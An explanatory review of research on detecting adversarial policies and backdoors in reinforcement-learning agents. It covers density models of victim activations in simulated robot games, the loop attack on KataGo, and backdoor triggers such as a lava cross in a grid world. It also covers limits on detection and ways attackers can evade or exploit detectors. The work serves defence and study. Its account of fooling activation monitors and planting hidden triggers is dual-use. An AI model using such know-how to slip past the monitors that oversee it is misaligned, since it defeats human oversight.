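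The separation is believable, since t-SNE would be unlikely to pull apart two sets of activations that were thoroughly mixed in the original 128 dimensions. It suggests that a classifier trained on both kinds of play could tell them apart. It is weaker evidence for a detector fitted only to ordinary play, because t-SNE used the adversary's activations to draw the map. t-SNE also has no built-in way to score a new timestep. Each map includes only one ordinary opponent, so it cannot show whether two ordinary opponents would separate just as clearly.

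The scatter is harder to interpret because t-SNE tends to shrink sparse regions and stretch dense ones. It does this because $\sigma_i$ is larger where points are sparse and smaller where they are dense. A set of points can therefore look more or less spread out than it really is. The victim's activations may well vary more against the adversary than against ordinary opponents, but computing their variance directly would be a better test.

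The maps also depend on the perplexity. Gleave and colleagues tried eight values from 5 to 1,000 and chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture. A high value makes some sense here, because 5,000 timesteps make up only about 29 episodes at the median episode length in Kick and Defend. With a perplexity of 5 or 10, most of a timestep's neighbours would probably be the moments just before and after it. But because the value was chosen for the clarity of the picture, the map illustrates the result rather than testing it independently.

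### Confused or merely unfamiliar

In the interview with Filan, Gleave interpreted these results to mean that the attack systematically finds situations that make the victim very confused or make some of the network's features much larger than usual. He thought this went beyond showing the victim something unfamiliar.

Gleave also gave his best guess at how this might happen, though he said that nobody understood the mechanism well. In self-play, a kicker might learn that the direction a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and step to one side in response. An adversarial goalkeeper that twists its limbs into an extreme position could push this feature far beyond its usual range, making the normally useful step so large that the kicker loses its balance.

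The results for random opponents support one part of this reading. These opponents made the victim's activations nearly as unusual as the adversary did, but they hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so something other than unfamiliarity must explain the adversary's wins.

The density model cannot identify what makes the activations unusual, because two opponents can have similar scores while pushing the activations in different directions. Testing Gleave's explanation would require checking which individual units went beyond their usual range. A stronger test would reset those units to typical values during play and check whether the kicker stayed on its feet. Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim to its opponent's position, but they report no comparable experiment on the activations.

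In a summary of the work, Gleave described the adversary's observations as "on the manifold of naturally occurring data", in contrast to doctored images that could never occur in reality. Such observations can still be rare in self-play, so his description is consistent with the finding that the activations are off-distribution.

### From unlikely activations to an alarm

To turn this analysis into a detector, someone would have to choose a threshold and count the errors on each side of it. Gleave and colleagues did neither, so they report no detection rate or false-alarm rate for timesteps, episodes or opponents. Even a large difference in average likelihood does not determine how often an individual episode against the adversary would look normal.

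The number of opponents is also too small to estimate an error rate reliably. Even if a threshold had raised no false alarm on either of the new goalkeepers in Kick and Defend, its true false-alarm rate for new goalkeepers could still be high. If that rate were $q$, the chance of no false alarm on either would be $(1-q)^2$, which is still 5% when $q$ is 78%.

Each victim faced the most successful of five adversaries that Gleave and colleagues had trained against it. That adversary may also have the most unusual effect on the victim, in which case the other four would be harder to detect. None of the five was rewarded for keeping the victim's activations normal.

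The recordings also left out the LSTM, the component that stores the kickers' and wrestlers' memory of earlier timesteps. Gleave and colleagues recorded only the feed-forward layers. An adversary could in principle build up an unusual state in the victim's memory over many timesteps, and the model could detect it only through its effect on the recorded layers. This limitation does not apply to the runner.

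No later study appears to report error rates for this exact method, which fits a mixture model only to ordinary play and then tests it on adversarial opponents. The closest figures come from the classifiers of Caulfield Curley and colleagues, which were trained on labelled attacks. *Know Your Enemy*, a further account of those experiments, reports that the classifiers' accuracy of about 98% on sequences also holds when they classify live, at each timestep of an episode.

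*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes an attack through neutral agents that share the victim's environment, makes the stronger claim that existing detection methods work only when the attacker manipulates the environment and that none can detect its attack. However, it infers this from the kinds of attack those methods were designed to detect. That is a reason to doubt detectors of tampering, but it doesn't show how well a density model of the victim's activations would perform.

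### Traces of an attack inside a Go program

The simulated robots are small networks by current standards. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) checked whether an attack also leaves traces in the activations of a much stronger player, KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the whole group.

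KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every move. In games that it went on to lose, it typically put this above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error with the prediction loss

$$L = -\ln q$$

where $q$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A loss after 99% confidence in victory gives $L = 4.6$, compared with 0.01 for a win. In the games that the adversary won, the average prediction loss was well above that of ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

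A defender cannot use this number as an alarm, because calculating it requires knowing who won. During the game, the defender has only KataGo's estimate, and an estimate of 99% looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. In one game shown by Wang and colleagues, this happened between moves 248 and 272. A defender could see these swings as they happened, but they might come too late to help, and close fights in ordinary games might cause similar ones.

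In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, an alarm would have had to come more than 100 moves before the end to be useful. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround a group of KataGo's stones at around move 74 and completed the trap at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved the group with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. The game lasted another 109 moves, so if KataGo had corrected its estimate 50 moves from the end, it would have been 59 moves too late.

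To find out where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete loop, and in the other they had broken the loop by moving a stone one space or changing the colour of one or two stones. They chose changes that kept the best next move and the safety of every group the same, and the score the same or almost the same. Any large difference in the activations should therefore come from the loop. Of the three pairs, they constructed one by hand, took one from a game between a team member and KataGo, and based one on a game against the adversary.

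Each layer that Wang and colleagues examined has 256 channels, and each channel has one activation for every point on the board. In layer 26, two channels differed across the whole board between the looped and unlooped positions. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. As a control, they made a similar small change to a position in which the loop was already broken, and the two channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between the vulnerable version of KataGo and a later version whose training included looped positions.

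David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that the network misjudges loops because it counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a group's liberties passes from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a loop, that information may return to where it started and be counted again, making the network judge the group to be very safe. Loops are rare in ordinary games, so training would have done little to correct the mistake. The activation results fit this account but do not confirm it. Wang and colleagues caution that the two channels may not be the root cause, since the versions of KataGo with and without training on loops already differ noticeably a few layers earlier.

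Wang and colleagues found the two channels by comparing each position with an altered copy, which they could make only because they already knew that the loop was the problem. A defender facing an unknown attack in a live game would not know which feature of the board to change. The defender could monitor the two channels, but this would protect KataGo only against attacks that involve loops, and it could cause false alarms. The same channels also stood out, more faintly, in the third pair of positions, where the looped group was safe and KataGo was winning. The researchers did not measure how often this happens in ordinary games.

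A defender could fit a density model without knowing about loops in advance, but the model could easily miss a change in so few channels, just as it can miss a shift in a single direction of the robots' activations. Suppose a defender averaged each of the 256 channels over the board, and the averages followed a single Gaussian in ordinary positions. If a loop shifted two averages that were independent of the rest by five standard deviations each, a detector based on that Gaussian with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss more than half of the looped positions.

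## Why an unusual opponent need not be a hostile one

A density model can fail by overlooking an attack, as it might with the loops in KataGo's games. It can also fail in the opposite way, by raising an alarm over an opponent that is merely strange. Strangeness and hostility are easy to confuse because the best-known adversarial policies have both. It helps to separate four properties that an opponent can have:

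- It is new if the victim never met it, or anything much like it, in training.
- It is off-distribution if it makes the victim's activations unlikely under a model of ordinary play.
- It is harmful if the victim wins less often against it than against ordinary opponents.
- It is adversarial if an attacker chose it to beat this particular victim.

An anomaly score measures only whether the victim's activations are off-distribution. The defender mainly wants to know whether the opponent is harmful, because that affects whether the victim should change its behaviour.

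No detector can tell from the victim's activations whether an opponent is adversarial, because that depends on the opponent's history. The victim's weights are fixed, so two opponents that move in the same way produce the same distribution of activations, even if an attacker trained one and the other came to move that way by accident. In his interview with Filan, Gleave called it a misconception that the work is all about security, because a benign opponent always has some chance of triggering the same failures.

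The opponents that Gleave and colleagues tested combine the four properties in different ways:

| Opponent | New? | Off-distribution? | Harmful? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker that lies down in contorted positions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocker that moves at random | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Goalkeeper that moves at random | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Sumo wrestler from another training run | Yes | Yes | Varies | No |
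| Blocker that trips a retrained runner | Partly | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary blocker, against a runner retrained only on an adversary | No, but forgotten | Not measured | Yes | No |

The case for an alarm based on activations rests on three premises:

1. Adversarial opponents win by creating states that the victim rarely met in training.
2. Those states produce activations that are unlikely under a model of ordinary play.
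3. Benign opponents do not produce such activations.

A threshold on the anomaly score could separate adversarial opponents from benign ones if all three were always true, but each is true in some cases and false or doubtful in others.

### Do adversaries win by creating rare states?

Besides the attack that uses loops, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to pass when passing loses the game. (In Go, two passes in a row end the game.) In 250 games played without lookahead, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges these games because they are so different from the ones it played against itself. They then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against such passes, which confirmed that the adversary won by provoking them but did not test whether KataGo passed because the games were unfamiliar.

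A better test is to change what the victim encounters in training. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this with robots sharing a simple environment with a simulated human. An adversary controlling the human could make the robots perform worse, because their networks had not learned to disregard the human and unfamiliar movements could still disrupt them. The experimenters then trained robots alongside a human that walked in a random direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another, which covers more of the space than a plain random walk. After this training, the adversarial effect was no longer apparent. This is fairly good evidence for the premise in a small environment, but according to the paper, such broad coverage may be infeasible in more complex ones.

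Experiments on Go by Tseng and colleagues suggest that a hostile opponent also need not be an unusual one. They trained a version of KataGo for nine rounds, in each of which it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. After each round, they retrained the adversary to beat the updated KataGo. By the end, KataGo reliably beat every earlier adversary when it used a moderate amount of search. The final adversary still won 42% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. Another adversary, trained separately, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps. All these adversaries relied on loops, which were no longer rare in KataGo's training.

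The premise could still hold if these particular loops were rare, but calling them rare means little without a measure of how similar two positions are, because almost every Go position after the opening is new in some respect. To a human player, the differences between the loops are subtle, and they hardly change how difficult the attack is to stop. If the measure is the likelihood of the victim's activations, the premise is no longer separate from the claim that these states produce unlikely activations, and win rates alone cannot test it.

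### Strange opponents that lose

Even when adversaries create rare states, rarity alone does not beat the victim. Random and motionless opponents almost always lost in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so Gleave and colleagues concluded that most victims can handle off-distribution observations unless someone has optimised those observations to do harm.

The evidence from humanoid sumo is weaker than it looks, because a wrestler that flails or goes limp will lose by falling almost at once, whatever the victim does. You Shall Not Pass is a fairer test because a blocker can lie on the ground for the whole episode without losing. The runner faced plenty of strange behaviour there and still almost always reached the line, but this result comes from a single runner.

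As further evidence, Gleave told Filan that the OpenAI team that trained the victims had pushed one of them with random forces during play, and that it coped well.

In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of episodes, but it is hard to tell whether they made the kickers perform any worse. To judge that, we would need to know how often the same kickers fail to score in an empty goal.

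In a later experiment that allows a rough comparison, Caulfield Curley and colleagues had three kickers each play three adversarial goalkeepers. The kickers won 55.3% of episodes on average, so the goalkeepers won at most 44.7%, which is within the range for goalkeepers that do nothing useful. In most of these pairings, though, the adversary had trained against a different kicker, which probably made it less effective. The best adversary for a given kicker lowers that kicker's win rate considerably more.

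An anomaly score cannot show whether an opponent is harmful. It can show that the victim is in a rare state, but not whether that state is one of the few that make the victim fail.

### Adversaries that trip the victim

Some adversaries do not depend on confusing the victim. Gleave and colleagues retrained two versions of the runner from You Shall Not Pass, one against only the original adversary and the other against either that adversary or the ordinary blocker, picked at random for each episode. They then trained a new adversary against each version, and both new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

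By then, both runners had faced a blocker on the ground during retraining, so the general sight was familiar, although the exact posture may have been new. Much of the harm seems to come from physical contact. Both new adversaries also beat the original runner, to which a blocker on the ground was still new.

Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging because retraining appeared to protect the runner against confusion and forced the adversary to interfere physically. It is less encouraging for a defender who relies on activations. Gleave and colleagues fitted the density model only to victims that had not been retrained, so nobody knows what retrained runners' activations look like before they trip. If the activations are normal until contact, an alarm would come too late. Even an early alarm might not help if the fallback is to play without seeing the opponent, because the runner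 would not see the body it needs to step over.

In the same experiment, an ordinary blocker became more harmful without changing, because the runner it faced had been retrained. The runner that retrained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. The runner that retrained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of episodes against it, compared with 48% before retraining. Whether an opponent is strange or harmful depends on the victim, so a defender who retrains the victim has to record ordinary play again and refit the density model.

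### Do rare states show up in the activations?

The density model results support the second premise on average, since both the adversary and random play made the victims' activations much less likely than ordinary play did. The evidence for individual timesteps is less clear. Caulfield Curley and colleagues drew their own t-SNE map of the kickers' activations and found considerable overlap between adversarial and ordinary play. They infer that the adversary mostly produces normal-looking activations, with small changes that lead the kicker to act badly. The maps by Gleave and colleagues, by contrast, showed clear separation.

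The difference may simply come from how the two studies grouped their data. Gleave and colleagues made a separate map for each victim, while Caulfield Curley and colleagues pooled data from three kickers, whose networks started from different random weights. The tenth unit in one kicker's network need not respond to the same thing as the tenth unit in another's, so pooling could have produced part of the overlap. Repeating Caulfield Curley and colleagues' analysis one kicker at a time could settle the question.

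A more basic reason to doubt the premise is feature collapse, in which a network treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one. It is unknown whether adversaries commonly exploit such states, partly because researchers have mostly studied adversaries that had no reason to avoid detection.

### Do benign opponents look normal?

The third premise is the weakest. An opponent that moves at random is benign, yet it produced activations almost as unlikely as the adversary's. Similarly, Caulfield Curley and colleagues found that classifiers separated ordinary play from the rest but often confused random play with adversarial play. They argue that real opponents seldom act at random, and that a false alarm would do little harm because a victim that ignores a random opponent will probably win anyway.

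That reply does not apply to the two new wrestlers in Sumo Humans, which made the victim's activations as unlikely as random play did. Bansal and colleagues trained them on the same task and with the same method as the familiar wrestler, but from different random seeds. A wrestler should expect to meet opponents like these, so it would be unwise to ignore them.

The Sumo results also show that a hostile opponent can do less harm than an ordinary one. The kneeling adversary won less often than ordinary wrestlers did against two of the three victims, so a defender who cared only about results would have worried more about the ordinary wrestlers in those cases.

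A defender can fit the model to more opponents, which should help with wrestlers like these but less with styles that nobody has recorded. For example, a person might control one of the sumo robots through a motion-capture suit, fighting from a low, wide stance and circling the opponent instead of charging. This is a sound way to wrestle, but if self-play never produced it, the victim's activations may well be off-distribution.

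The defender could not tell from a high anomaly score what would happen next. The victim might cope well. It might lose because the person is a better wrestler, in which case the defeat is an ordinary one, and hiding the person's position from the victim would probably make matters worse. The low stance might instead drive some feature in the network to an extreme value, so that the victim falls over much as it does against an adversary. The person might also have chosen the stance after studying recordings of the victim's defeats, which would make the same movements adversarial.

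This ambiguity also arises in human play. Filan described how, as an inexperienced Go player, he could fall behind when someone played a move that resembled a standard opening but required a different reply. Gleave thought this was a good intuition for what happens to the victims, though he was wary of comparing people with neural networks. A hostile opponent also need not be a program trained against the victim, since Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce several of their attacks on Go programs by hand.

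### A limit on every detector

How much of this confusion could a better detector remove? Let $P$ be the distribution of the victim's activations in adversarial play and $Q$ the distribution in benign play. Any detector that looks only at the activations amounts to a set $A$ of activations that it flags. Its detection rate is $P(A)$, the probability of landing in that set during adversarial play, and its false-alarm rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set can achieve:

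$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

It follows directly that

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. *Kullback Liebler 1* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives a formula that makes the overlap explicit:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 1 - \int \min\{p(h), q(h)\}\, dh$$

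where $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves an equivalent result for the two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate and the rate of missed attacks always add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. A detector reaches this minimum if it flags activations whenever they are at least as likely in adversarial play as in benign play.

That best detector needs to know both densities. A model fitted only to ordinary play supplies an estimate of one of them, so it can fall well short of the limit. A small invented example shows by how much. Suppose a runner's activations at each timestep are of just three kinds, with these probabilities:

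| Kind of activations | Adversarial opponent | Familiar benign opponent | New benign opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Sharp sidestepping | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Flailing | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The first comparison is between the adversary and the familiar opponent. The smaller probabilities in each row are 0.40, 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to an overlap of 0.45, so the total variation distance is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A detector that flags both sidestepping and flailing catches 60% of adversarial timesteps and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. This gap of 55 percentage points is the largest that any detector could achieve.

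If the benign opponent is instead the new one, which often forces the runner to sidestep, the overlap rises to $0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.60$ and the limit falls to 0.40. A detector could still reach that limit by flagging only flailing, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

But a density model fitted to games against the familiar opponent cannot flag flailing alone at any threshold, because sidestepping was the rarest kind of activation in those games and so gets the highest anomaly score. With a high threshold, the detector flags only sidestepping, catching 10% of adversarial timesteps and wrongly flagging 40% of benign ones. With a lower threshold, it also flags flailing, and the rates rise to 60% and 50%. The detection rate therefore exceeds the false alarm rate by at most 10 points, compared with 40 if the detector flagged only flailing.

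Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the same limit to study how well a detector can distinguish machine-written text from human writing. They also give the corresponding limit on AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial case scores above a random benign one:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$$

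With the new benign opponent in the example, this comes to 0.82 for a single timestep.

Their main point is that the limit on detection rises as evidence accumulates. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance between the combined samples approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the two sources differ at all. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples.

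Longer matches should therefore help a defender, but the gain is slower than the formula suggests because neighbouring timesteps are far from independent. All the timesteps in a match also come from one opponent, so a longer match gives a clearer picture of how that opponent affects the victim but cannot separate opponents that affect the victim identically. If 20% of benign opponents moved exactly as the adversary does, the limit would stay at or below 0.80 however long the match lasted.

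The limit is not the main obstacle for the goalkeepers that researchers have tested. Caulfield Curley and colleagues had equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary episodes, so the 98% accuracy of their sequence classifier means that its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 96 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two groups must therefore be at least about 0.96. This distance could be much smaller for other goalkeepers, and an attacker may try to reduce it deliberately. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that aim to be statistically undetectable.

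### When novelty is reason enough for caution

A defender could reply that it does not matter whether an opponent is hostile. Nobody knows how well the victim will play in situations unlike those it learned from, so it may be sensible to switch to a safer behaviour either way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, takes a similar view of detection in reinforcement learning. Designers cannot anticipate every event an agent will meet in the open world, so the detector is meant to recognise unfamiliar situations, whatever their cause.

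The review distinguishes changes that affect only what the agent observes, such as nightfall, from changes in how the environment behaves, such as different friction on a car's tyres. The opponent is part of the victim's environment, and a new one changes how that environment responds to the victim's actions. This is a change of the second kind, whether or not the opponent is hostile. On this view, an alarm about a new sumo wrestler is correct, because the victim is in an unfamiliar environment.

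The reply works when unfamiliar opponents are harmful often enough to justify using the fallback. Suppose switching to the fallback raises the victim's chance of winning by 60 percentage points against a harmful opponent and lowers it by 20 points against a harmless one. Switching then helps on average if more than a quarter of the flagged opponents are harmful. If the fallback has almost no downside, as when a car slows down slightly on an empty road, even a small chance of harm justifies it. Playing blind against a capable opponent has a much larger downside.

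To count as harmful, an opponent must also do harm that the fallback can fix. The fallback masks the victim's view of its opponent, so it helps only when the harm comes from how the victim responds to seeing that opponent. A strong new wrestler may win more often than the victim's usual opponents, but the victim will probably do even worse if it stops looking at the wrestler.

The experiments give little reason to think that most unfamiliar opponents are harmful in this way. In You Shall Not Pass, random and motionless blockers hardly ever won, and a false alarm about them would matter least. The serious mistakes involve capable newcomers, so the defender needs to know how many capable newcomers there are per attacker. That ratio depends on where the victim plays. It may be very high in a friendly tournament and much lower on a public server where anyone can practise against the victim indefinitely.

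An attacker who knows about the detector can also exploit the victim's caution. A blocker could writhe on the ground until the runner stops looking at it, then stand up and block normally. In the system that Caulfield Curley and colleagues built, kickers stay blind to the opponent for the rest of the episode after an alarm. A runner that did the same could do worse against this blocker than a runner with no detector.

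## Error rates of detectors that have seen only normal behaviour

There are no published error rates for mixture models tested on adversarial opponents, so a defender has to look to related tasks. In each task, a detector that has learned only from normal behaviour has to spot doctored screens in Atari games, hidden triggers that an attacker planted during training, faults in a simulated spacecraft, or a language model that answers by a flawed rule. The results show what this kind of detector can do, but they are not estimates of the share of adversarial opponents it would catch.

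### Two measures of error

Many of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three anomalous cases score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal cases score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the anomalous case scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

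AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a defender can't use it to work out how often the alarm will sound. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more useful for this. The experimenter lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of anomalous cases, then measures the share of normal cases it also flags. A detector that guessed at random would flag about 95% of normal cases. In the small example, catching all three anomalies requires a threshold of 3, which also flags half of the normal cases.

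A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 can still have a false-alarm rate of 50%. A few anomalies with low scores barely reduce the AUROC, but catching them requires a lower threshold, which also flags more normal behaviour.

### One Gaussian per action in Atari games

The method closest to a mixture model fitted to a victim's activations is the one that Zhang and colleagues tested on agents for six Atari games. They recorded the last layer before each agent's output, compressed its 512 activations to 50 dimensions, grouped the recordings by the action the agent chose, and fitted one Gaussian to each group. A new state's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest Gaussian:

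$$M(h) = \min_a\, (h-\mu_a)^\top \Sigma_a^{-1} (h-\mu_a)$$

They also tried a robust version that fits each Gaussian only to the most tightly packed subset of the recordings, so that outliers cannot stretch it.

Half of the states in each test were anomalous. On such a set,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

where both rates are per state. An accuracy of 50% means that the detector flags normal and anomalous states equally often, and 90% means that the two rates differ by 80 percentage points. The table gives the median accuracy over twelve tests of each kind (two per game), with the range in brackets. The threshold was meant to give false alarms on 5% of normal states.

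| Anomaly | Plain distance | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the screen | 51% (50–74%) | 89% (63–99%) |
| Pixel changes computed to mislead the agent | 97% (88–100%) | 95% (91–99%) |
| Screens from a different Atari game | 50% (49–99%) | 95% (46–97%) |

The plain version is very good at catching the misleading pixel changes. The attacker in these tests can read the network's weights and computes the small change that pushes the agent towards its least likely action. But the detector does no better than chance on most screens from a different game. When a Breakout agent receives screens from Space Invaders, its activations usually stay within the normal range. Feature collapse could explain this, although Zhang and colleagues did not test for it.

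Zhang and colleagues considered this a failure because they wanted to catch every kind of abnormal state, but it might suit a defender who worries about flagging harmless newcomers. The plain score rises when someone has optimised an input to mislead the network and often stays low when the input is merely strange, which is roughly the distinction the defender wants. The robust version detects novelty better but loses that selectivity. It would be rash to rely on the plain score's selectivity in the robot games, where random opponents made the victims' activations almost as unlikely as the adversary did.

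The threshold also did not work as intended. Zhang and colleagues took it from a table of the chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom. They prove that, if the activations are Gaussian, a normal state's distance from the Gaussian for its own action follows this distribution. They state that the score, which is the smallest distance over all actions, follows it too. In general it does not, because taking the minimum can lower the score but never raise it.

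For example, suppose two actions have one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1, centred on 0 and 3, and the detector flags any state more than 1.96 from the nearest centre. With a single Gaussian, this threshold would give 5% false alarms, half on each side. With two, a state from the first action that strays to 2.5 passes because it is close to the second centre. Only states that stray away from the other centre still cause false alarms, so the rate falls to about 2.5%.

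The published accuracies confirm that the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the intended one. In the racing game Enduro, the plain version's threshold was meant to give 10% false alarms, but the detector reached 99.3% accuracy on misleading pixel changes. Even if it caught every anomaly, its false-alarm rate was at most 1.4%. The minimum may not be the only reason, since non-Gaussian activations would also shift the rate.

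The robust version seems instead to raise too many false alarms. With a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, its accuracy in Enduro was about 96.5% on both misleading pixel changes and foreign screens. Because the two figures are so similar, it probably caught nearly all of both, which would put its false-alarm rate at about 7%.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed some anomalies into the fitting data. With clean fitting data, the robust Breakout detector classified about 88% of states correctly when the anomalies were screens from Asterix, another Atari game. Its accuracy fell to 48% when such screens made up just 1% of the fitting data. A defender who records "ordinary play" on a public server would therefore need to be fairly sure that no adversary is already playing there.

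### Hidden triggers in a grid world

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker secretly trains into a network and can later set off with a chosen signal, the trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, planted one in an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding lava. When some of the lava squares form a cross, the agent walks into the lava. Each square looks ordinary, so the trigger can be recognised only by the squares' arrangement. Without the trigger, the agent completed about 95% of episodes, a rate similar to that of an agent with no backdoor.

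This detector is simpler than a mixture model. It uses 10,000 clean episodes to set a normal range for each of 64 units, for example from the unit's 2nd to its 98th percentile. It then counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold. Like a diagonal Gaussian, it ignores correlations between units, but the best version still caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

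That result is the best of 720 combinations of nine ranges and 80 thresholds. A defender who has never seen the trigger could not tell which combination was best. This is probably a modest problem, because most of the nine ranges gave an AUROC above 0.95 and a defender could set the threshold from clean episodes alone.

Vyas and colleagues also tested a defence that cleans the agent's observations before the agent sees them. It removed a conspicuous white square from the Breakout screen but failed against a subtler trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks. This is consistent with the idea that activations can reveal triggers that are hard to detect in observations, but it isn't a direct comparison, because they reported results for the cleaning method only in Breakout and for the activation detector only in the lava world.

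### Backdoors in the robot games

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defends players against backdoors, using the same simulated robots as the experiments on adversarial policies. The games are You Shall Not Pass, Sumo Humans and Run to Goal, in which each robot tries to get past the other. The attacker has tampered with the victim's training, and the opponent triggers the backdoor with a particular sequence of movements. Like an adversarial policy, the trigger reaches the victim only through the opponent's body.

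The detector scores the network's output, the probabilities it gives to its possible actions, and not its inner layers. If $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$ at timestep $t$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean play, the score is

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from that constant, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance for a Gaussian with diagonal covariance.

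The backdoor had opposite effects on the spread of this score in different games. In Breakout, a backdoored agent's scores varied more than a clean agent's. In Sumo Humans, a clean wrestler's scores varied widely, while a backdoored wrestler's were abnormally concentrated. Yu and colleagues attribute this concentration to the backdoor making the wrestler follow a fixed strategy instead of reacting to its opponent. A detector that flags only high scores could miss such a wrestler.

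The full detector for these games combines the average score, the share of timesteps with a rare score, and the density change rate, which measures how abruptly the score's density changes from one timestep to the next. Yu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes per game. The table shows the share of triggered episodes it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones.

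| Game | All three quantities | Density change rate only | Without density change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 92% | 78% | 52% |
| Sumo Humans | 88% | 72% | 45% |
| Run to Goal | 90% | 75% | 50% |

The detector in the last column comes closest to scoring each timestep separately, and it misses about half of the attacks. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the full detector. Abrupt changes seem to reveal more than unusual values do, at least for backdoors that switch on partway through an episode.

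Detection also came early enough to help. After several suspicious timesteps in a row, the system replaced some of the victim's actions with the most common clean action for that point in the episode. In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the victim's win rate from 18.3% under attack to 50.2%, slightly above its normal 48.7%. The result is surprising, and worth replicating, because the replacement actions depend only on the timestep, while good timing in this game depends on the opponent.

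The formula for the detection score assumes a list of separate actions, but the robots apply continuous forces to their joints, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how they calculate the score for these forces. They also acknowledge that new opponents may require recalibration, and they leave attackers who deliberately minimise the score for future work.

### Faults in a simulated lander

OOD-RL-Bench is the broadest comparison of detectors in reinforcement learning among these studies. Mittag and colleagues used one trained agent that lands a small spacecraft in the game LunarLander. Their detectors use the lander's states (its position, speed, angle and so on) and transitions (how these change after each action), not the agent's activations. The researchers trained each detector on 30 clean episodes, then tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine kinds of fault, which they introduced a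 third of the way through the episode.

The table shows results for six of the eight detectors, averaged over the nine faults. The first two measures are per timestep. The delay is the average number of timesteps between the fault and the first alarm. If no alarm came, the delay is recorded as 334.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics model | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
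| Statistics over recent timesteps | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

Kernel density estimation is the method here most similar to a mixture model. It centres a small peak of probability density on every recorded point and adds the peaks up, somewhat like a mixture with one component per point. The learned dynamics model instead predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the error of the best of several sampled predictions. It can therefore detect an implausible transition between two ordinary states.

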